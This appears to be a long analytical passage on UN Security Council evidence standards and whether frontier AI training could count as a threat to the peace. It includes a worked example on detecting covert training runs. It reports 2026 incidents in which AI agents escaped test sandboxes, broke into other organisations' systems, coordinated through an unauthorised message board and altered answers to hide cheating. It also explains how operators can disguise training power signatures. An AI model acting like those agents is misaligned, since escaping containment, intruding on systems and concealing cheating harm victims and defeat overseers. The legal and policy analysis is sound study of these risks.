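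The Charter still obliged EU governments to freeze Kadi's assets, but the EU's highest court would not let them do it in this way. The European Commission, the EU's executive, tried to satisfy both. It obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again in November 2008. He sued again and won in 2010. The Commission, the EU's member governments acting together, and the United Kingdom appealed. They argued that judges should not second-guess the Security Council on security, especially since the EU did not have the underlying intelligence.

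The European Court of Justice rejected the appeals on 18 July 2013. It required the listing to have a "sufficiently solid factual basis", though the EU did not have to hand over every document. The EU authority had to show that at least one of its reasons was well founded and serious enough to justify the freeze, and the listed person did not have to disprove them. If the authority could not disclose secret evidence, it could show it to the judges alone or give the person a summary. If it had no evidence to produce, the judges would decide the case without it.

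This happened to Kadi. Most of the reasons in the summary were specific enough for him to answer. One alleged that people may have planned an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia at the premises of a Bosnian bank in which he was a major shareholder. He denied knowing of any such plan, and the EU had nothing to support the claim. The court examined the other allegations in the same way and found that none justified the freeze. It found only that nobody had substantiated the accusations, not that Kadi was innocent of them all.

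The burden of proof therefore fell on the accuser, as it would before the International Court of Justice but had not in the case of Iraq. Without that rule, a man's property could be frozen for years on an allegation that no judge had tested, though the governments had a fair point that the EU might lose a case because another country would not share its intelligence. The ruling gives a government that wants a listing enforced in Europe a reason to share evidence that a court can examine.

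The judgment came too late to make much difference to Kadi, because the UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after eleven years.

### The Ombudsperson

Kadi left the UN list through a procedure that the Council had created partly in response to cases like his. Resolution 1904 of December 2009 set up an independent Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the Al-Qaida list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, was the first Ombudsperson.

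The Ombudsperson first spends several months collecting information from the petitioner, the governments concerned and the committee's experts. Some governments have agreed to share classified material, but the Ombudsperson cannot force any of them to. The Ombudsperson then puts the allegations to the petitioner, usually in person, and writes a report for the committee. The petitioner can answer the substance of the allegations but may never learn who supplied the information behind them.

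Prost had to choose a standard of proof, because the Council had not set one. She asked whether there was sufficient information for a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. This standard is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the information need not be admissible in a criminal court. She thought that appropriate because a listing is not a conviction, but its effects are serious enough to require more than bare suspicion. The Ombudsperson applies the test to the facts at the time of the review, so someone who supported Al-Qaida in 2001 may come off the list if he has since left the group.

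At first the committee could ignore the Ombudsperson's report, because removal still required every member's consent. The Council changed this with resolution 1989 in June 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions on the person now end after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. A member that disagrees can ask for the question to go to the Security Council itself, where a permanent member could presumably use its veto to keep the name on the list. In the rule's first decade, no member took that step and the committee never overruled a recommendation.

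Like snapback, the 2011 rule changes what happens if governments fail to agree, but under this rule disagreement ends the sanctions. A government that wants to keep a person on the list must persuade all the others or take the dispute to the Council, and it may prefer to give up a weak case.

By early 2024 the Ombudsperson's office had completed 100 cases (United Nations, 2024). Petitioners had won 70 and lost 30, and as a result 65 people and 28 organisations had left the list. A later report that year (United Nations, 2024) added one removal and one refusal, with four cases pending. The success rate seems to be falling. A 2021 report counted 65 successes in 88 cases (United Nations, 2021), so petitioners won only five of the next twelve. Twelve cases are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect the rate to fall if the people with the best arguments had applied first.

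The petitioners' 70% success rate does not show that 70% of the names on the list do not belong there, because people with a strong case are more likely to apply and some successful petitioners had changed since the committee listed them. Even so, in 70 cases a review found no adequate reason for sanctions that every state was still enforcing. The public cannot judge the refusals because the office never names unsuccessful petitioners.

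The Ombudsperson covers only the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. People the Council has sanctioned over North Korea or Iran must apply to a "focal point" in the UN Secretariat, which passes requests to the relevant committee and cannot make a binding recommendation. Sanctioned states have no comparable reviewer.

### Sanctions for suspects in the Hariri killing

Membership of Al-Qaida is at least a continuing danger, but in resolution 1636 of October 2005 the Council provided for sanctions on people only suspected of a single past crime. The crime was a bombing in Beirut on 14 February that year, which killed Rafik Hariri, a former Lebanese prime minister, and 21 other people. Many Lebanese blamed Syria, whose troops were then in the country.

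This time the Council appointed a commission to investigate, led by the German prosecutor Detlev Mehlis. It reported in October that there was "converging evidence" of Lebanese and Syrian involvement. An electronic copy of the report showed that Mehlis had deleted the names of several alleged plotters, including the brother and brother-in-law of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Mehlis said he removed them when he learned that the report would become public, because the allegation was uncorroborated and readers might take it as fact. He was right to be careful, as one of the commission's witnesses publicly withdrew his testimony the next month.

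The Council adopted resolution 1636 unanimously under Chapter VII, after its sponsors dropped an explicit threat of sanctions against Syria itself. It determined that the killing "and its implications" threatened the peace, and ordered Syria to cooperate with the commission. It also imposed a travel ban and an asset freeze on anyone the commission or the Lebanese government designated as a suspect, unless a member of a new committee objected. The Council stated that these measures were "without prejudice" to a later judicial finding of guilt or innocence, and they were to end once all investigations and trials were over.

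This resolution was more honest than resolution 1530, because it described its targets as suspects. Its main weakness was that it did not say how strong a suspicion had to be. It also did not distinguish between suspects who might flee or destroy evidence and those already in custody, for whom a freeze is harder to defend.

The committee never listed anyone, but the case of four Lebanese generals suggests how a listing could have gone wrong. Lebanon arrested them in 2005 on the commission's recommendation and held them for almost four years without charge. In April 2009 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a court set up to try the case, ordered their release because its prosecutor did not have enough evidence to indict them. In 2020 the Tribunal convicted a member of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, in his absence, and its appeals judges convicted two more men in 2022. After fifteen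 years of investigation, the trial judges found no direct evidence that Syria had been involved, though it may still have ordered the killing.

### Standards for expert panels

The Council came closest to writing rules of evidence in December 2006, when its working group on sanctions set out methods for the Council's expert panels. The Council had sent such panels to trace arms, diamonds and money in several African wars, and companies and officials named by the panels had complained that the accusations were unfair. The working group set out the methods in response, and the North Korea Panel of Experts later adopted them.

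Experts should use verified documents and, where they can, rely on what they have seen themselves. They should corroborate their claims with credible sources and be as open as possible about where the information came from. If they have to protect a source, they should explain why and keep the material safe. The panel should also consider printing the replies of the people and companies it accuses. Several panels later adopted stricter rules of their own, such as requiring at least three independent sources for a claim they could not check directly.

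Spain's accusation against ETA would have failed this test, since it came from one interested government and nobody had verified it. But the Council did not make the standards binding, even on the panels. In resolution 1732 it only took note of them "with interest" and asked its committees to do the same. The standards apply only to the experts who write the reports, so the governments on a committee can list a person on evidence that the committee's own experts would not have published.

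## Whether AI training could count as a threat to the peace

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The largest runs use many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and most of the companies running them are making a commercial product. Any harm from a dangerous model comes after training, when someone misuses the model or it acts in ways its developer did not intend. The Security Council has never found that anything of this kind threatens the peace, but it has applied the term to much more than armed conflict.

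### Terrorism, weapons and Ebola

The Council began broadening what counts as a threat to the peace in earnest in January 1992, when it met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. In a presidential statement, it declared that "non-military sources of instability", including economic and ecological ones, had become threats to peace and security. The statement imposed no duties, but later resolutions did.

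In resolution 1373 of September 2001, the Council treated every act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace. It ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny terrorists shelter. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) traces the Council's whole counter-terrorism machinery back to this resolution. The resolution matters for AI because the Council used it to reach private people and banks by telling governments to regulate them. The Council could likewise order a government to license or inspect its AI companies, which the Charter does not bind directly. However, the Council adopted resolution 1373 seventeen days after attacks that had killed almost 3,000 people, when the danger was already evident.

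Resolution 1540 of April 2004 is a closer precedent. The Council affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to the peace and ordered every state to keep them from non-state groups. No such group had a nuclear weapon, but investigators had recently exposed the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had sold centrifuge technology through private firms and middlemen. The Council was therefore acting on a danger that lay mostly in the future, depended on technical knowledge and spread partly through business.

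Parts of resolution 1540 might already apply to AI. The resolution requires states to control "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government could argue that this covers an AI model able to help design a biological weapon, although it is unclear whose control list would count. The argument would not extend to a model that is dangerous only because its developer cannot control it.

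One important difference from AI training is that, by 2004, treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons and restricted nuclear ones, so the Council was helping to enforce rules that most states had accepted. It did not have to decide for itself whether nerve gas was dangerous or how much was too much.

The Council moved further from armed conflict in September 2014, when it determined in resolution 2177 that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. A virus has no intentions and the Council accused no government of wrongdoing, which helps the argument that an AI system acting against its developer's wishes could also count as a threat. But the outbreak had already killed about 2,600 people, and the presidents of the three worst-affected countries had asked for help. The Council did not cite Chapter VII, and it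 mostly requested aid and an end to travel restrictions.

Even a pandemic does not always lead the Council to find a threat to the peace. By July 2020 COVID-19 had killed about half a million people, but the Council said only that it was "likely to endanger" peace, which is the language of Chapter VI rather than Chapter VII.

### The climate draft

On 13 December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change and security proposed by Ireland and Niger. The draft would have asked the Secretary-General to build climate risks into the UN's work on preventing conflict, and it contained no threat of sanctions. More than 110 states co-sponsored it. Twelve Council members voted for it, India joined Russia in voting against, and China abstained.

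Russia argued that the draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one and give the Council a pretext for getting involved in almost any country. India said the subject belonged in the UN climate negotiations, where every state has a voice. A failed draft settles no legal question, so the veto left open whether climate change falls under Article 39. But it showed how hard it is to get agreement on a gradual risk that comes from ordinary economic activity and that another forum is already discussing. AI training shares both features, which makes it more like climate change than terrorism here. Russia has since used much the same objections against discussing AI.

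### What the Council had heard by the end of 2025

Britain chaired the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* quotes Secretary-General António Guterres on a possible "defining moment" for hate speech and disinformation. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China said AI must not become a "runaway horse" and that the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all.

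The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) also lists informal gatherings, including one in December 2023 on AI and hate speech. At the 2024 meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that AI was not "a cake for a small group of people" and opposed discriminatory barriers, presumably meaning American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China (Zhang 2024, *China’s envoy*). The British statement, Kariuki's *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, was more optimistic.

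South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third meeting on 24 September 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, said that if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, he asked governments to prepare for an irreversible loss of control even if it was unlikely. He added that rival countries might not trust each other, so they would need technology to verify any agreement. The other expert, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, worried that a handful of companies in a few countries were building all the most advanced models.

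China was fairly open to involving the Council. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI lethal autonomous weapons* also quotes him on the Council's role in "managing non-traditional security risks". The American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

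On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, which was about to leave the Council, issued a statement on AI and international peace. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, only France, Denmark and Greece joined it, making France the only permanent member to sign.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 was its first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the risk that people lose control of it. France, which held the presidency, convened it during the General Assembly's busiest week. Bengio spoke again, this time as co-chair of a scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly had created. The other speakers were Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run two of the leading AI companies, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models.

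A year earlier Bengio had mostly talked about the future. Now he could point to events. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, sets out the main ones:

- In May, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were involved in an incident at RubyGems, a public library of software.
- In July, OpenAI agents escaped from the sealed environments in which the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.
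- Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

The UN scientific panel had just published its own account of the July break-in, which described the agents coordinating through an unauthorised message board. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account of that week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports both events.

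In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, his own text of the speech, Bengio said the agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating and had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human". He told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat". He knew many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, and he replied that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

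The evidence of past events here is better than most of what the Council has acted on. OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, the victim kept a detailed log, and a UN body examined the case. By contrast, when Colin Powell described Iraq's weapons in 2003, Council members had to trust a government's secret intelligence.

The evidence proves only that the agents broke into computers, which is serious, but no state was attacking another. The incidents happened after training, when companies were testing or using the models. To treat training as a threat, one has to argue that companies that cannot contain their present agents should not be building stronger ones. That inference is reasonable, and the incidents make it much stronger than it was in 2025, but it is still a forecast about models that do not exist yet.

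### What the speakers asked for

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio, one of four speakers, proposed a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also called for governments to license frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, much as they license nuclear power.

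Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He proposed common standards for measuring what models can do, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing warnings. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for loss of control and a way for states to check each other's compliance.

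Delangue's company had been the victim in July, but he was the least alarmed of the four. He warned against science-fiction imagery and said the greatest danger was an imbalance of power between those with strong AI and those without it. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and he favoured open-source models. This would also suit his business, just as strict licensing might suit a large company that could afford to comply.

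Most of these proposals could go into a treaty or voluntary standards without using Chapter VII. But some would help the Council if it ever had to judge a particular case. An agreed definition of an incident would let members debate whether one had occurred without first debating what the word meant. A system for checking commitments would produce evidence that did not come only from a rival government.

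### The permanent members' positions

France made the most direct case for involving the Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The argument is clever because it ties AI to dangers that the Council already recognises as threats. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and called for global rules made within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary said that governments must ensure AI is safe and that the companies are open about it (尚 and 谭 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

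Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. He also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Donald Trump shared this view. Earlier in the month he had called claims that AI might threaten human existence false, and a UN spokesman had contradicted him (Vesti.az's *ООН*). In the week of the Council meeting, Trump said that AI should stay "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with Xi Jinping's.

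China supported international rules, but on conditions. In remarks reported in 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Fu Cong asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, with the UN as the main channel. He also said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and he criticised exclusive "small circles" that force others to pick a side. China can therefore favour governing AI in general and still oppose measures that stop a particular country from developing it.

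Russia objected to the Council as the forum. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said the Council has too few members from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and that Western states might use it to impose their own interests. He wanted AI-assisted cyberattacks discussed in the UN's cybersecurity process and military AI in the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which had agreed on a report earlier that month. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) also quotes him as saying that each state decides for itself how to keep AI under human control. Taken literally, that would give the Council little role in how a state supervises AI training on its own territory.

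Neither forum that Repkin named deals mainly with a company losing control of a model during testing, which was the risk the meeting was about. So Russia's objection is stronger for cyberattacks and weapons than for that risk. Repkin's complaint about representation is harder to dismiss, because a Council finding could bind nearly 180 states that had no vote.

The Council is not known to have adopted a resolution or a presidential statement at the meeting. The United States opposed global governance of AI and Russia opposed the forum, so all five permanent members could have agreed on little. Council members also reportedly had tense talks that month over wording about technology in a statement for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks.

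The Council returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Guterres asked for common minimum requirements for frontier systems, shared methods of verifying risks, and independent oversight. He said the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising the peace. But accidental loss of control was again one concern among many. The three dangers he stressed were AI on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and countries (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Fu said that AI could help keep the peace or make conflicts escalate (People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026).

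### "Aware but Unwired"

New York University researchers examined the Council's readiness in the Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a 2026 study subtitled "Aware but Unwired". They argue that the Council knows about the risks but has no organised way of dealing with them. They identify five gaps:

1. The Council has no regular access to technical experts on AI.
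2. It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.
3. Its existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
4. It has barely worked out how AI bears on finding a threat to the peace under Article 39.
5. It has not kept up with the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as monitoring sanctions.

The lack of doctrine on AI training under Article 39 need not stop the Council, which acted on Ebola without a developed doctrine about disease. The lack of expertise is a more practical problem. When North Korea's plutonium did not match its waste, the IAEA could explain to the Council what the mismatch meant. No agency has a comparable mandate to examine AI training. The UN scientific panel can describe risks, as it did after the July break-in, but it does not inspect data centres.

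Attribution is also difficult, though the study is mainly about attacks that use AI, where it may be unclear who was responsible. Training needs a large data centre, which has an owner and a location, but outsiders who know where it is may still not know what its computers are computing or for whom.

The researchers doubt that the permanent members could agree on a new Council body for AI. They recommend regular briefings, better use of existing expert groups, and some clarification of what Article 39 covers. They also suggest that repeated debates may gradually create customary international law, which arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Such a custom may be forming around human control over weapons, which many governments describe in the same phrases. A custom limiting AI training is much less likely to form, because the country with the most advanced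 AI companies openly rejects international control, and a state that consistently objects to a new custom is generally not bound by it.

### The case for counting it

The legal argument in favour starts from the Council's very wide discretion under Article 39, which the Council has already used to address new kinds of threat. Nothing in the Charter requires the danger to be military or deliberate, or the conduct to be unlawful. Companies do most of the training, but the Council can act through the governments that regulate them.

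The factual argument has become much stronger since 2023. The people building the most powerful AI systems now tell the Council that those systems could be catastrophic. Amodei said that a badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). On 12 September he had published an article urging AI companies to slow down together, which he thought could add a year or two before models reached critical levels. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Companies may exaggerate what their products can do for commercial reasons, but they have less obvious reason to invent grounds for governments to restrict them.

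Waiting for certainty could also make prevention impossible. Health officials can measure an outbreak while it grows, and a state usually needs years to build a nuclear bomb, so there may be time to act on the evidence. But if Bengio is right that loss of control over AI could be irreversible, proof might come too late for anyone to act on it.

### The case against

No treaty forbids training a powerful AI model. The Council could still find a threat to the peace, but it would lack the kind of written standard that helped make earlier findings workable. When Iran broke its safeguards obligations, inspectors could compare its conduct with a written agreement. There are no agreed limits on computing power or a model's capabilities, and no duty to declare a training run. If the Council set such limits itself, it would invite the complaint made about resolutions 1373 and 1540, that it was legislating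 for the whole world.

Experts also disagree about the danger. Delangue told the Council that fear should not drive decisions about AI. Yann LeCun, who briefed it in December 2024, has long dismissed the idea that AI will escape human control. The Council does not need scientific agreement to act, but it had that agreement about Ebola and nuclear weapons. A government that wants to resist a finding about AI can easily quote a respected scientist. The sceptics' position has weakened since the summer of 2026, because they can no longer say that agents never escape containment. They can still argue that a break-in at a software company is far from a catastrophe.

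The most serious objection is that most large-scale training is ordinary commerce. The same chips and many of the same methods produce translation tools, medical research and chatbots that over a billion people use. A finding that large training runs as such threaten the peace would apply first to American and Chinese companies, since they run most of the largest ones. To act against a smaller state, the Council would have to explain what made that state's training different. It might point to missing safeguards, a military purpose or the breach of an agreement, but it could not infer any of these from the size of a data centre.

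The legal argument that AI training could count as a threat to the peace is stronger than the legal argument against it. A court would be very unlikely to hold that dangerous AI falls outside Article 39. The objections concern whether the Council could describe the danger clearly enough for a finding to be fair and useful. It probably could not yet do so for training as such.

### A finding about AI and a finding about a state

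The answer also depends on whether the Council makes a general finding or one about a particular country. It could declare that dangerous AI in general threatens the peace, as it did with terrorism and the spread of weapons. The Council would not need evidence about any particular country, because it would not be accusing one. It could then impose duties on every state, such as registering large training runs, testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. If the Council had exaggerated the danger, the burden would be spread widely and no innocent state would have been singled out.

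This approach would be slow. Resolution 1540 required states to pass new laws and asked them to report within six months, but a few had not sent a first report nearly two decades later. This approach would also put duties on the permanent members' own companies, which gives those members a reason to oppose it.

A finding that a named state threatens the peace by training a prohibited model would differ from a general finding that such training is a threat. The Council would have to decide what was happening in that state's data centres, possibly relying on its rivals' claims, and the harm from a mistake would fall on one country. The Council would not legally need to make a general finding first. But without one, or a treaty, the state could fairly ask which rule it had broken and why nobody had objected when others did the same.

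A general finding would make it easier to prove a case against a particular state later. If every state had to register large training runs and admit inspectors, the Council could base its determination on a state's refusal, as it did with Libya, without knowing what the computers were doing. How the Council might handle a specific suspicion and how to get the votes are separate problems.

A general finding should not replace evidence about the state concerned. Two years after making such a finding in resolution 1540, the Council still considered the facts about North Korea and Iran individually and passed separate resolutions on them. It took less care after the Madrid bombings, when it wrongly blamed ETA.

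The Council could also respond to an event without blaming anyone, as it did with Ebola. If an AI system were spreading through hospitals and power grids in many countries, members might quickly agree, without needing a theory of AI risk, that its spread threatened the peace and that states should help contain it. But this determination would come after the training run that produced the system had ended.

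## A suspected training run before the Council: a worked example

No state has yet been accused before the Security Council of training a forbidden AI model, so this example is invented. Suppose that most states have joined an agreement that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, and that companies must register their advanced AI chips. One member is a middle-sized country with no permanent seat on the Council. The operator of its largest data centre has declared that the centre only runs existing models for customers, which is legal.

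During a routine count, inspectors find that 20,000 registered chips are missing. Satellite images show a new building on the edge of the site, and the grid is delivering about 32 megawatts to it for no declared use. The government says that the operator sold the chips and that the building is a cryptocurrency mine. Intelligence analysts in two other countries think someone is training a model there and could finish in about ninety days.

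### Whether ninety days is realistic

The largest training runs of 2024 took up to about ninety days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that training times for the leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. If that trend has held, the longest runs would now take around seven months, though developers may have kept them shorter by using more chips.

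A training run can be too long to be worthwhile, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake one who started early. In a simple model, the longest worthwhile run in years is 1 divided by the combined yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and computing per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips provide 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. The combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, which gives a limit of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

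An agreement that slowed progress would make waiting less attractive. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses much lower growth rates for a world with such an agreement. These rates total about 0.49 a year, so a secret run could be worth continuing for about two years. Ninety days is therefore short for a whole run but reasonable as the time remaining when monitors first notice something.

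The level of the cap matters at least as much as the length of the run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that caps training at 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a standard unit, typically reaches about 40% of its rated speed in training. At that speed, 20,000 H100s would reach the cap in a day and a half, and in ninety days they would perform about sixty times as many operations. The Council could not act in time to prevent the breach of such a cap, but it might still stop the model from becoming much more capable.

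Under a looser cap, the run might be legal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several proposed agreements, two of which set the cap at 10²⁷ operations. These chips would need about four years to reach it. The accusers would therefore have to show both that someone was training a model and roughly how much computing had taken place.

### What the signs can show

The amount of electricity is consistent with the accusation. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s and their cooling would use 32 megawatts on average, about as much as 26,000 American homes. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a large constant load is not enough on its own to identify AI.

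Satellite images are better for locating a data centre than for finding out what it does. Above about 10 megawatts, a data centre needs cooling equipment that looks out of place beside a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe one test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above that size but missed the four smaller ones. Epoch AI warns that images may not show clearly who owns the chips or who is using them.

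A power meter at the site could reveal more. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking this rhythm even when its speed changes. In tests on simulated data centres, the method used five minutes of readings to detect at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, and it wrongly flagged 1% of sites that were mainly running existing models.

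An operator can disguise the rhythm by varying how much work the chips do between exchanges. The most effective version hid training in 73% of the five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed 87% of the runs. The disguise also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93%.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other work, such as running a finished model on large batches of questions, can produce a similar rhythm. The method also needs a trusted meter that takes at least two readings a second. The grid's ordinary customer meters record only every fifteen minutes or every hour, so outsiders could not use the method on the new building without access to it.

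Even with a meter, inspectors would struggle to tell whether the run had passed the cap, because the energy a calculation uses depends partly on the operator's choices, such as how precisely the chips store each number. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing could have taken place. Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty by rerunning some of the declared work and measuring its power use, but they need the operator's cooperation to do so.

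The missing chips are better evidence than the power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread a run over many sites. But a gap in a register does not show where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Some of the rest belong to known companies, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner. Poor records could be the explanation, as with Iraq's 6,500 missing bombs.

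The two signs are stronger evidence together because the new building uses about as much power as the missing chips would. This match makes the government's story hard to believe but does not prove that anyone is training a forbidden model. The operator might have hidden the chips to run an existing model for the country's intelligence service, or to avoid tax.

A witness from inside the building could help. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images, inspections for hidden sites and simple classification based on power use as supplementary evidence, because a determined state could evade all three. They have more confidence in security features inside the chips, in devices that record the data passing between chips, and in whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Of these, only the methods that rely on people are close to ready.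 Iraq showed the danger of trusting a single informant, but inspectors with access could check an engineer's account against the machines.

Without access, the Council could fairly say that 20,000 chips are missing and that the government has not explained the power use, but not that the country is training a prohibited model. With access, inspectors could count the chips within hours and collect a day of power readings, so the main difficulty is getting the inspectors in.

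### From referral to sanctions

The table assumes that the Council accepts that a prohibited training run can threaten the peace.

| Step | Evidence needed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | None under the Charter. The agreement may require a finding by its own governing body. | None in the Council. |
| Emergency meeting | None. | None to call it. If a member objects to the agenda, nine votes settle the matter and no veto applies. |
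| Article 34 inquiry | Enough doubt for members to want the facts. | Nine, with no veto. |
| Article 40 call | No fixed standard, but preferably a finding of a threat. | Nine, with no veto. |
| Article 41 sanctions | A finding of a threat, which could rest on the state's refusal to cooperate. | Nine, with no veto. |

Any UN member can bring the case to the Council under Article 35 of the Charter, and the Secretary-General can do so under Article 99. A referral by the agreement's inspectorate would carry more weight than an accusation by a rival. The IAEA's 1993 report on North Korea is a good model because it claimed no more than the inspectors knew.

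The Council can hold an emergency meeting within hours. It should invite the accused state to reply, and the accusers should explain how they reached their estimate of ninety days. If the run will take two years instead, the Council has time for a proper inquiry.

The Council could send technical experts to investigate under Article 34. It has normally treated a decision to investigate as substantive, so a permanent member could veto it. Because the investigation would fall under Chapter VI, a member that is a party to the dispute should abstain, though the United States, Britain and France voted in January 1992 on a resolution about their own accusations against Libya. The accused state could also refuse to let the experts in.

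**A call to pause.** If the Council fears an inquiry will take too long, it can go straight to Article 40. It could order the country to stop any training in the building, keep the chips where they are, and admit inspectors with a power meter within 72 hours. To avoid a dispute over whether the order is binding, it should cite the article and use mandatory language, as it did with Iran in 2006. It would be safer still to determine first that the unexplained signs and the lack of a credible answer threaten the peace.

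A pause suits Article 40 better than a ceasefire because it does less to favour either side. Training software regularly saves its progress, so an innocent developer can continue later from almost the same point. Inspectors can also check that chips have stopped more easily than they can check what running chips are doing. If the building's power use falls from 32 megawatts to almost nothing, its chips cannot be doing much work. Inspectors might still miss chips hidden elsewhere.

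Baker and colleagues list "precautionary pauses" among their responses to ambiguous findings. They would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and then use more intrusive checks. They reserve pauses for extreme cases because of the economic cost.

**Sanctions.** If the country refused, the Council could find that its refusal threatened the peace, as it did with Libya, and ban sales of chips, cloud services and data-centre equipment under Article 41. These measures might do little to stop the run, because the data centre already has its chips. A ban on new chips would mainly prevent a larger run later, and a ban on cloud services would matter only if the developer was also renting computers abroad. Cutting off spare parts and repairs could slow the work as machines failed, unless the operator had stocked up. Within ninety days, sanctions would be useful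 mainly as a threat to make the government accept the pause.

### How fast the Council has acted

The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after its nuclear test of October 2006. It imposed them on Libya over the Lockerbie bombing 138 days after Britain sent Libya the charges, and on Iran about 455 days after the IAEA Board first found it non-compliant. At the Lockerbie pace, the Council would impose sanctions about seven weeks after the suspected model was finished, and at the Iranian pace, about a year after.

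These figures depend on when one starts counting. The charges against the two Libyans came almost three years after the bombing. The IAEA had reported most of Iran's breaches two years before the Board called them non-compliance. North Korea's case looks much slower if one starts with the IAEA's first referral in 1993, thirteen years before the sanctions. The invented case is more like that earlier suspicion than like the nuclear test.

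In 2006 the Council acted quickly because its members had little left to argue about. North Korea had itself announced the test, which defied the Council's warning, and China was willing to vote for sanctions. Laboratory confirmation came only after the vote, so it was not the reason for the speed.

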